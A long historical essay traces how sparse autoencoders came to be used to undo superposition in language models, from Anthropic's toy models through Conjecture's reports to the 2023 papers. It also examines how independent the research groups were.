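By the end of 2021, there was decent evidence that some directions inside a transformer are interpretable. Apart from Arora and colleagues' work on word senses, there was much less reason to expect more of these directions than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published on 14 September 2022, gave a more general reason. Less than 13 months later, two teams had used that reason to justify fitting a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a trained language model.

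### Storing two features in one number

A real language model is a poor place to test the superposition hypothesis, because nobody knows what its true features are. Elhage and colleagues instead trained very small networks on artificial data in which they had chosen the features themselves. The network takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers, and tries to get the list back:

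$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. In the data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In one experiment, a network had five hidden dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it kept more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

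The smallest case, with a single hidden number and two equally important features, each active with probability $p = 1 - S$, shows why. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, $p/2$, its expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. It could instead store both with opposite signs, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only the first feature is active, the two outputs before the ReLU are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, and the ReLU turns the negative one into zero. Recovery fails only when both features are active at once, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

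When both features are always active, storing one gives a loss of 0.083 and storing both gives 0.333. When each is active a tenth of the time, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003. Storing both is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in the networks they trained. With more dimensions, they found that the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, pentagons, tetrahedra and the triangle of directions at 120° from the earlier example, but they suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to the toy model.

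They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, it computed more of these values than it had neurons, so a network can apparently compute with superposed features as well as store them. These results came from toy networks, and their link to real ones was indirect. For example, some neurons in the toy networks responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to several others, which resembled what people had already seen in language models.

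### Three strategies for undoing superposition

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition largely because of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature involved in deception takes part in a particular computation. Superposition makes that list hard to compile.

"Toy Models of Superposition" described three strategies for dealing with superposition. The first was to train models without it, for instance by adding an L1 penalty on their activations. The second was to use dictionary learning to find the overcomplete set of directions in an ordinary model after training. The third was to combine the two, reducing superposition during training enough to make the directions easier to find. The paper presented all three as likely to work on toy models but seemingly very difficult on large language models.

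Removing superposition would probably make a model worse. Many features are extremely rare (a language model may represent a person whose name comes up less than once in a million words), and giving each one its own neuron would require far more neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each input, might reduce the extra computation. Dictionary learning doesn't change the model, so it can't hurt performance, but researchers then have to find the feature directions without knowing how many there are.

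The second half of the toy network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b)$, takes a compressed vector and returns the sparse features in one pass. The encoders in the sparse autoencoders of 2022 and 2023 would have the same form. But the toy network learned $W$ using the true feature values, whereas researchers studying a real model have only the compressed vectors.

### Conjecture's test with known features

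Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a simple network could find the directions from compressed vectors alone. They reported their first results in mid-December 2022, three months after the Anthropic paper, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a blog post from the AI safety company where they worked.

They started with artificial data, so that they would know the right answer. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. To make each data vector, they switched on about five of the 512, gave each a random strength and added them up. They made some features much more common than others because they expected real features to differ in the same way.

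They then trained an autoencoder on these vectors. Its encoder computed $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ and its decoder computed $\hat x = Dc$, with every column of $D$ held at length one. Training minimised

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |c_i| ,$$

where $m$ is the number of directions in the dictionary and the reconstruction error is the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. The true features do not appear anywhere in this loss. If the columns of $D$ end up pointing along them, it is because those directions allow an accurate and sparse description.

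To check this, the three researchers needed a score that ignores the order in which the autoencoder lists its directions. They used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For a learned dictionary $D$ and a set of true features $F$,

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(D, F) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \ \max_{d \in D} \ \frac{d \cdot f}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert} .$$

For each true feature, one takes the cosine of the angle between it and the closest learned direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is the average over all true features. Suppose the true features are the three directions at 120°, and the dictionary contains the first, the second and a duplicate of the first. The best matches have cosines of 1, 1 and −½, so the score is 0.5. A dictionary with all three true directions scores 1, and would still score 1 with a hundred useless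 directions added, because the score depends only on the best match for each true feature. Conjecture acknowledged that the score also does not count redundant copies.

With a dictionary of 512 directions, the autoencoder recovered the true features when the penalty $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. If the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. If it was too high, too few hidden units were active and the reconstruction error rose sharply. The size of the dictionary mattered less. At $\alpha = 0.1$, recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features.

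Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were slightly surprised that a sparse autoencoder recovered the true features of toy data, and a couple of other researchers working on the same problem seem to have been surprised too. They had thought the autoencoder might well learn directions that reconstruct the data but did not generate it. They could cite a textbook proof that L1 minimisation recovers sparse combinations, and a 2022 study by Whittington and colleagues in which autoencoders recovered true features under similar constraints, but intuitively they had doubted it would work. They published early mainly to tell others that no fancy sparse coding method is needed, at least on toy data. Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, but five years later it was still not obvious to people looking for this kind of tool that one would work.

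### Choosing the settings without an answer key

A real model has no known features to compare against, so one can't compute the MMCS and tune the penalty to maximise it. The Conjecture post proposed three substitutes for the MMCS.

One substitute was to count dead neurons, meaning hidden units that never become active. On the toy data, these appeared when the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too high. Among the settings without dead neurons, the largest dictionary with the highest penalty had exactly 512 directions and $\alpha = 0.177$, inside the range that worked. Another substitute was to look for a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss hardly change. That range coincided with good recovery on the toy data, but the right dictionary size was hard to determine from it.

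The last was to train dictionaries of several sizes and compute the MMCS between each one and those larger than it. The reasoning was that two dictionaries that had both found the true features must be similar, while two that had not would usually differ, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways.

A mistake in the loss made the search harder than necessary. The loss divides the total activity by the dictionary size $m$, so doubling the dictionary halves the penalty on each unit of activity, and the coefficient $\alpha$ has to double to compensate. This is why the experiments seemed to show that larger dictionaries need higher penalties. A reader of the post suspected something like this, and Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly". When other researchers dropped the division, one penalty coefficient worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

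### Weak results on a language model

The three researchers then tried a real transformer, a six-layer model with 31 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. They took activations from its MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers, and the tests gave different results than they had on the toy data. Even with 102,400 directions, there were no dead neurons. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model with 256-dimensional internal vectors represents more than 100,000 features, about 400 per dimension. But the MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4, so most of the directions in one dictionary had no close counterpart in another. If the autoencoders were finding the model's real features, they should have found the same ones each time.

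Conjecture suggested that the dictionaries might have been too small or trained too briefly, that the activations might contain noise the toy data lacked, or that a real feature might be spread over a range of directions. Another possible reason was that MLP activations are mostly positive, whereas the toy features could point in any direction. The toy data also had only two features per dimension, which several readers thought was far too easy.

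Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because many people took it more seriously than the warnings around it. At the time, the figure made the method look expensive. The post estimated that extracting features from the largest models this way might cost more than training them, and described models built without superposition as increasingly attractive.

### From a tiny transformer to Pythia

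The project moved slowly at first. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted on 30 April 2023, described work done mostly in January and February. They used a harder toy problem, with eight features per dimension, and a much smaller language model, with an internal vector of 16 numbers instead of 256. The results on toy and real data now looked alike. They suspected that the earlier autoencoders had been severely undertrained. They very tentatively estimated that the layer they examined had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label.

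The slides list labels for a random sample of 31 directions. Some are clear, such as full stops after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", decimal points in inequalities, and Greek letters. Six are marked as definitely or possibly polysemantic, including one that responded both to "Eqs" (for equations) and to fragments of words about the brain. Another seemed to be broken. Sharkey and colleagues had yet to show that their directions were less polysemantic than neurons or random directions, but the sample was the first sign that the method from the toy experiments could find readable directions in a transformer.

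Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs then repeated the experiments and released their code, which the original team could not do because its own code was proprietary. They reproduced the toy results by 2 June. Two weeks later they reported results on a small transformer with an internal vector of 32 numbers, which suggested a reason for the low MMCS scores. When they looked at individual matches instead of the average, the directions fell into two groups. Some had a nearly identical partner in larger dictionaries, while others matched no better than random directions would. Most directions in a dictionary of 512 had a partner, while a dictionary of 2,048 had more directions with partners, but they were a minority. The average could therefore be low even as different autoencoders found more of the same directions.

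By September the work had grown into a full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The peer-reviewed version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The table lists these steps in order, along with two intermediate reports from July.

| Date | Step |
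|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | Anthropic publishes its toy models and suggests dictionary learning as one remedy |
| Mid-December 2022 | Interim report: a sparse autoencoder recovers known features from toy data, with weak results on a language model |
| 30 April 2023 | Update: toy and real data look alike for a very small transformer |
| 2 June 2023 | Replication on toy data, with public code |
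| 16 June 2023 | Replication on a small transformer |
| 5 July 2023 | Tentative report of more than 600 monosemantic features in a small language model |
| 17 July 2023 | Report that sparse coding beats alternative methods on automated interpretability |
| September 2023 | Preprint on the Pythia models |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic publishes its dictionaries for a one-layer transformer |

### Cunningham and colleagues: scoring features automatically

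The preprint used two public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mainly looked at the residual stream, the same running total of layer outputs that Yun and colleagues had decomposed in BERT. Its vectors have 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix $M$ for both halves of the autoencoder:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^{\mathsf T} c .$$

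The rows of $M$ are the dictionary, and each has length one. The loss is the squared error plus $\alpha \sum_i c_i$, without the division by dictionary size.

A dictionary of a thousand directions is too large to label carefully by hand, so they used a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2023. A language model reads samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Because the test text included random samples as well as the strongest examples, the score partly avoids a weakness of the word intrusion test, which covered only the top words.

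The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature for the number 5 scored 0.57, and one described as "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. A feature for parts of names scored 0.33 and one for legal terms 0.19. The lowest score went to a feature that the language model described as "actions performed by a subject or object", a description that was worse than none. A low score can mean that the feature has no single meaning, or only that the description was wrong.

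Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 of their features with equally many from several simpler methods, including the original coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than the others. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The method may work less well late in a network, but Cunningham and colleagues also pointed out that late features are often best described by what they make the model output next, and the scoring procedure gives the describing model only the input text.

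### Changing a model's answer through its features

Yun and colleagues had shown what activates a direction in BERT, but not whether BERT makes any use of it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by editing activations while the model was running. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", for which the right continuation is "Bob". They ran the model again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the feature coefficients $\bar c$ from this second run, and copied some of them into the first:

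$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, f_j .$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $F$ is the set of features to change. If these features carry the information about who should get the snack, changing them should move the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence. An automatic search over 50 examples determined the order in which to change the features.

Editing the sparse features brought the model equally close to the target with fewer changes than editing PCA components, and the total size of the edit was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity and not just from using an autoencoder. With higher penalties, however, the reconstruction was less accurate and the edited model stayed further from the target even after many changes.

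Cunningham and colleagues also removed single features. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to write "let's" and possessives. Other features responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The researchers chose these examples themselves, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

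### Why Anthropic gave up on sparse models

Anthropic explored all three strategies in its 2022 paper before settling on one. Bricken and colleagues say that building models without superposition first seemed the cleanest approach, even if the models would be too weak for practical use. They trained models to have sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. That removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

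Their explanation was the four-feature example given earlier, in which a neuron that fires for two unrelated features gives a lower loss (about 0.7) than one that fires for a single feature (about 0.8). Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.4. The neuron lowers the loss by exactly the amount of information in its state, and a neuron that is on half the time carries more information than one that is on a quarter of the time. The result is the same whether or not the two features are related.

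The argument depends on using cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on. With squared error, the same predictions give an average loss of ½ whether the neuron fires for one feature (¾ × ⅔ = ½) or two, so mixing unrelated features does not lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, but that a sparse autoencoder avoids this particular problem because it is trained on squared error.

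The remaining option was to decode an ordinary model. The classic dictionary learning methods had serious problems with overfitting, and Bricken and colleagues questioned whether they would scale and whether they were too powerful, as described earlier. They called the sparse autoencoder a "weak" dictionary learning algorithm and considered its weakness an advantage.

### Anthropic's dictionaries for a one-layer transformer

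Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They describe it as in some sense the simplest language model that people profoundly don't understand. They had analysed a one-layer attention-only model, but the neurons of an MLP can't be eliminated from the equations in the same way.

They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 directions to 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096. More training data made the features subjectively sharper. Some hidden units died during training, so they periodically reset the encoder weights of these units to match data vectors that the autoencoder was representing badly. Conjecture had hoped to use dead neurons as a sign that a dictionary was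 big enough, but they can't be a reliable sign of this if resetting a dead unit lets it find another feature, as Bricken and colleagues report.

*Towards Monosemanticity* found no satisfactory single number to show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does in most of machine learning. Instead it set out three criteria for a useful decomposition. People should be able to describe when each feature is active across varied data, not only in the examples that activate it most strongly. Changing a feature should affect the model's later computation in a way that fits this description. Together, the features should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

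Testing a feature's later effects provides an independent check because the autoencoder trains only on the activations and gets no information about what the model does with them. If a direction that responds to Korean text also makes Korean tokens more likely, that agreement didn't come from the training objective. Bricken and colleagues argued in detail that several features are each a specific causal unit and don't correspond to any one neuron. They then argued more broadly that the typical feature is interpretable. They published visualisations of every feature in 90 dictionaries, with examples of text that activate it and the tokens it promotes, so readers could judge features that hadn't been hand-picked.

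Bricken and colleagues left open whether these features are the model's actual parts or only a convenient description. One can always train a dictionary with eight times as many directions as neurons, so its size alone is not evidence of how many features the model has. The better evidence is that similar features turned up in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model.

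### How the two designs differed

The two papers came out within a few weeks of each other and minimised nearly the same loss, a squared error plus an L1 penalty. The remaining differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Preprint, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) | MLP neurons (512 numbers) |
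| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder, plus an offset subtracted from the input and added back to the output |
| Activation vectors for training | About 7 million in the editing experiment | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Twice the dimension in the interpretability comparison | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 |
| Evaluation | Automated scores against simpler methods, editing of activations, case studies | Detailed studies of single features, a survey of typical ones, share of the layer's function explained |

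Tied weights use the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild the vector. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be similar anyway, and tying them halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction to call the feature. But tying can make detection less accurate. For example, if the features A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) are never active together, a tied encoder still computes 0.6 for A when B is active at strength 1. An offset of −0.6 removes this error but also reduces the correct reading for A from 1 to 0.4. An untied encoder can detect A with the direction (1, −0.75), which gives exactly 1 for A and 0 for B without an offset.

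Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the encoder and decoder weights on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations, which Anthropic was using. Anthropic's extra offset probably also matters more for MLP activations. The neurons of its MLP can't output negative numbers, so their average is well above zero. Without an offset, the autoencoder would have to use active features to reproduce that average for every input, and each of them would add to the L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues report that the offsets were quite important in toy models.

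The amount of data differed by a factor of more than a thousand. A feature active once in a million tokens appears about seven times in 7 million vectors and about 8,000 times in 8 billion. Conjecture's first attempt on a language model had used roughly 15 million vectors to fit as many as 102,400 directions. That is about 150 vectors per direction, compared with about two million for Anthropic's main dictionary, and it fits the later suspicion that Conjecture's autoencoders were undertrained.

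Cunningham and colleagues compared their method with others more systematically than Bricken and colleagues did, and they used multilayer models that other people had trained. Bricken and colleagues examined what individual features do much more closely, in a model small enough that a feature's effect on the output is fairly easy to trace. Because the teams used different models, layers and tests, their results can't show which encoder is better.

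## How independent the groups were

Anthropic's paper followed the preprint by a few weeks, and one online commenter concluded that the field was in a period of multiple discovery. Two similar papers appearing close together don't establish that, because Merton's definition also requires that the later group did not learn the idea from the earlier one. Here, two groups are independent if neither drew on the other and they had no recent source in common. They have a common source if both took the idea, or a large part of it, from the same third party. A group descends directly from another if it learned the method from that group's work.

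A group may have developed only some components of its method independently. Subramanian and colleagues cited earlier papers on sparse word vectors, so they took the decomposition from that work, but those papers had not used an autoencoder.

### What passed between Conjecture and Anthropic

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began Conjecture's December 2022 report by saying that Anthropic's recent results on superposition had prompted their search. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and two papers from the early 2000s for sparse coding, and chose the autoencoder as one of its simplest and most scalable versions. They cited none of the word-vector papers, including the 2017 paper that had used an autoencoder.

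Conjecture's report lists Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, among four people thanked for comments, so he probably read it before it came out. The acknowledgement doesn't give his employer, but by 2 June 2023 he was at Anthropic and had reproduced the toy result, as Cunningham and Riggs noted when they published their own replication. He had therefore repeated the report's main experiment at least four months before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

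Ideas had also moved the other way, from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others to the Conjecture team. The paper found that training a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a clean input from a noisy copy, makes its hidden units sparse without any penalty. The Conjecture team tried this method on their artificial data. It recovered the true features too, though usually a little less accurately than the L1 version, and the range of noise levels that worked was narrower than the range of penalties. The team had also hoped that adding some noise would make the L1 penalty easier to set, but it made little difference, so they left it out.

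By the time Bricken and colleagues published, they were using tools and findings from the other line of work. They mentioned Conjecture's mean max cosine similarity score as one of the few measures available for comparing sets of features. They also found a cluster of hidden units that were active on about one token in ten million and almost never interpretable. They suggested that this cluster might partly explain Robert Huben's June 2023 finding that some directions had close partners in other dictionaries and the rest had none. Logan Riggs (Logan Smith in their paper) had reported features that respond to every instance of one token and nothing else. In their view, these features appear because a small dictionary merges many narrower ones, such as those for the letter P at the start of a word in different contexts.

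Anthropic's researchers were clearly following the other group's reports during 2023. That doesn't tell us when they settled on the autoencoder, or why.

### The participants' accounts

Bricken and colleagues write that the interim reports "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models". Toy Models is an Anthropic paper, so "independently" can only mean that the outside researchers did not rely on Anthropic's unpublished experiments. Bricken and colleagues also credit Sharkey and his co-authors for focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on the autoencoder, while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches.

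According to their list of contributions, Bricken was the first on their team to implement sparse autoencoders and argue for them. Several authors also tried autoencoders and more traditional dictionary learning on toy problems and on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The entries are undated, so the work could have begun before or after Conjecture's report.

In later comments on Conjecture's report, Sharkey describes the preprint and the Anthropic paper as parallel works that both "used the method identified in the post" or a slight modification of it. He also says he supervised the preprint. One reviewer confused the dates and took the earlier work for a reproduction of Anthropic's. After a correction, the reviewer called the report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on", but the evidence can't establish that Anthropic did so.

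Huben, a co-author of the preprint, wrote in October 2023 that both teams had followed the lead of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but that he didn't know how directly their report had inspired Anthropic. He had not asked Anthropic to check his comparison. He believed that each team was pleasantly surprised to learn what the other was doing. His own team can't have been completely surprised, because two of his co-authors had written in June that Bricken had replicated the toy result. Perhaps they didn't know that Anthropic had gone on to do a full study.

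Everyone traces the work to *Toy Models of Superposition* and accepts that the Conjecture team was first to publish on the autoencoder as a remedy for superposition. Anthropic's acknowledgement of this is probably the most reliable statement, since it meant giving up some credit. Sharkey had an incentive to claim more credit, but he too calls the two later projects parallel. The published statements don't establish whether Bricken was already training autoencoders to undo superposition when he read Conjecture's draft. Dated code or notes from late 2022 would settle this.

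The preprint is much easier to judge, because it built directly on Conjecture's work. Cunningham and colleagues began by reproducing Conjecture's experiments, with Sharkey answering their questions, and he went on to supervise the project. They also took their long-term aim from Anthropic's 2022 paper. They end with the hope of "enumerative safety" and credit the idea to that paper, in which Elhage and colleagues had hoped to rule out deception with a full list of features.

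Teams that share an idea can still produce separate evidence that it works. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for German text and several for title case that resembled ones Riggs had found in a different model, at a different kind of layer and with different code. This is some reason to think that the features are more than an accident of one team's setup. The evidence is weaker because both models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and they may share a German feature simply because they were trained on the same German text.

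### Olshausen, Bricken and Templeton

Bruno Olshausen worked on more of these projects than anyone else. He co-wrote the 1996 paper on natural images and the 2019 paper that gave names to directions in word vectors. He and Yubei Chen, who had also worked on the 2019 paper, were both co-authors of the BERT study by Yun and colleagues. Olshausen then wrote *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* with Bricken, Rylan Schaeffer and Gabriel Kreiman. This denoising paper, whose method Conjecture had tried, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues thanked Olshausen for detailed comments on their draft.

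Bricken had also been a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, according to *Trenton Bricken*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Olshausen listed the same centre as his affiliation on the BERT paper. The groups behind the 1996 work on vision, the dictionary for BERT and the Anthropic paper therefore had some knowledge of one another. Bricken did not necessarily bring the method to Anthropic, though, since anyone could find sparse coding in a textbook.

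The denoising work matters more for independence because it shows what Bricken already knew. His Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), describes networks with 10,000 hidden units that he and his co-authors trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, so the hidden layer was more than three times as wide as the input. With enough noise, only a small fraction of the units were active for a given image, and many of the most active ones detected edges, like Olshausen and Field's basis functions. The networks stayed sparse even after the researchers gradually removed the noise.

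The reason has to do with the ReLU, which passes less noise the further a hidden unit's input is below zero. If the input without noise is exactly zero, the ReLU passes about 34% of the noise variance. If it is two standard deviations of the noise below zero, the ReLU passes about 0.6%, and if it is far above zero, nearly all. For a clean reconstruction, each unit's input should therefore be well below zero most of the time, and large when the unit is needed so that the noise can't switch it off.

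By late 2022, Bricken had worked with wide autoencoders whose hidden units were sparse. Some of the experiments used what he calls latent CIFAR-10, presumably vectors that another network had computed from the photographs. If so, he had trained such autoencoders on a network's activations, though to study how sparsity arises and not to interpret that network. He therefore had less need than most people to learn about the encoder from Conjecture. His thesis presents the denoising paper and *Towards Monosemanticity* as parts of one long study of sparsity, but he wrote it in 2025 and had to make its chapters fit together, so it may overstate the connection.

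Templeton, who wrote *Word Equations*, is almost certainly the Adly Templeton listed as a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*. Neither paper connects the two, but the name is rare and the subjects are close. *Word Equations* came out of an undergraduate thesis at Williams College, supervised by Duane Bailey. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists five early papers on the structure of word vectors, and *Word Equations* had cited four of them in 2020, including the 2017 paper that used an autoencoder. At the end of *Word Equations*, Templeton hoped to understand how such methods might apply to deep learning models. If this is the same person, someone on Anthropic's team had known about the 2017 autoencoder for at least three years.

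These connections make it harder to call Anthropic's work independent of the word-vector research. They also make it more plausible that Anthropic would have reached the autoencoder without Conjecture.

The two lines of work merged after 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and Hoagy Cunningham was a co-author. Any later agreement between him and his former competitors therefore comes from within one team.

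### Matrix factorisation in vision models

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had their own reasons to break activations into parts. They wanted to explain a classification through concepts, such as the wheel or the headlight that made a network answer "car", and not through a heat map of important pixels. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, took images that a network assigned to one class, cut them into crops and recorded the activations for each crop. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as

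$$x \approx Dz, \qquad D \ge 0, \quad z \ge 0 .$$

The columns of $D$ are the concepts. A person interprets each concept by looking at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. If a concept seemed to mix several things, the researchers repeated the factorisation at an earlier layer to split it. They also estimated how much each concept contributed to the network's answer.

The formula resembles dictionary learning but has no sparsity penalty. Zeros appear because coefficients can't be negative. For example, with the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), reproducing the vector (1, 0) exactly takes coefficients of 4⁄3 and −2⁄3. If negative coefficients aren't allowed, the best choice is 0.8 and 0, which leaves the second direction unused and only approximates the vector. Each dictionary also had far fewer concepts than the layer had neurons, because it described a single class. Such a method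 can find interpretable parts, but it can't test whether a network has more features than neurons.

In 2023, Fel and colleagues made the connection to dictionary learning explicit in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They showed that several methods for finding concepts solve the same problem under different restrictions. Clustering with k-means allows only one active direction per vector, principal component analysis requires perpendicular directions, and non-negative factorisation forbids negative numbers. Their work built on research into explaining image classifiers and did not rely on the superposition hypothesis.

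I would count this as an independent discovery of the decomposition but not of the rest of the package. The vision and language lines of work may still share an origin. Chris Olah, who later led interpretability research at Anthropic, had used non-negative factorisation on a vision model's activations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018.

Klindt and colleagues (2023) also worked on vision, but they started, as Conjecture did, from the superposition hypothesis, which implies that some directions should be easier to interpret than the neurons are. They looked for such directions in image classifiers and in recordings from the visual systems of animals, and scored them with an automatic measure that they had checked against human judgements. Their paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, appeared in the same month as Anthropic's.

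### Codebooks, independent components and brain cells

*Codebook Features*, which Tamkin and colleagues released in October 2023, changes the network itself. At each layer, the network compares its activation with a list of learned vectors, called codes, picks the few most similar and passes on their sum. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of chosen codes,

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i .$$

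A sparse autoencoder gives each direction a strength, whereas a code is either on or off. If the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only one can be chosen, the activations (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1) both become (1, 0). This discards information about strength, and the network needs further training to work with what remains. According to *Alex Tamkin*, a profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, the loss of performance is minimal.

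Both methods rewrite an activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large list. But Tamkin and colleagues were building a model that is easier to interpret, which is closer to Anthropic's abandoned plan of designing models without superposition than to its dictionaries. The two groups were also connected, because Tamkin is an author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its contributions statement lists him among people who helped with infrastructure, labelling features and commenting on the draft. His own group's paper came out three weeks after Anthropic's.

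Independent component analysis comes much closer to sparse coding, at least mathematically. Suppose the dictionary has exactly as many directions as the vectors have dimensions and reproduces every vector perfectly. The coefficients are then fixed at $z = D^{-1}x$. If one assumes that they are independent and usually close to zero, the most likely dictionary for $N$ data vectors is the one that minimises, up to scaling,

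$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_i |z^j_i| \; + \; N \log \lvert \det D \rvert .$$

The first term is the familiar L1 penalty. The second does the job that fixed lengths do in dictionary learning.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to trained embeddings in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They found axes that people could interpret, and similar axes in embeddings of different languages and of images. Their paper came out in spring 2023, before the preprint and Anthropic's paper, and built on a statistical method with a long history. Cunningham and colleagues compared their autoencoder with ICA.

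However, it can't return more directions than dimensions. In the earlier example with three directions at 120° in a plane, it would find at most two. So Yamagiwa and colleagues discovered that finished vectors split into readable, mostly inactive parts, but their method could not undo superposition.

Whittington and colleagues (2022) started from a question about the brain. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, they asked why some nerve cells respond to a single property of the world, such as the animal's location, when responding to a mixture of properties would carry just as much information. They answered that this happens because cells can't fire at negative rates and because firing uses energy.

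For example, two cells fire less in total when each represents one of two independent quantities than when each represents a mix of both. Suppose each quantity varies between −1 and 1. A cell that represents one of them needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero, so two such cells fire at a total average rate of 2. If the cells instead represent the sum and the difference of the quantities, each divided by √2, the represented values vary between −√2 and √2. Each baseline then has to be √2, and the total average rate rises to about 2.83.

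Conjecture's report cited the study by Whittington and colleagues as independent support for its toy result. In both, an encoder that needed little compute recovered the real causes of the data without being given them. But Whittington and colleagues were explaining brain cells, and their model had enough cells for each factor to have its own, whereas Conjecture had 512 features in 256 dimensions, so features had to share dimensions.

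### Counting the arrivals

The table includes the main groups from the word-vector period and those that appeared in 2022 and 2023. "None known" means that their papers and credit statements contain no sign of contact, which does not prove there was none.

| Group | Date | Stated source of the idea | Contact with others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 2015 | Sparse coding; the yes-or-no features of linguistics | None known | Independent |
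| Arora and colleagues | 2016 | Statistics of how words and contexts occur | None known | Independent for the rationale |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 2017 | Earlier sparse word vectors | None known | Direct descent for the decomposition, independent for the encoder |
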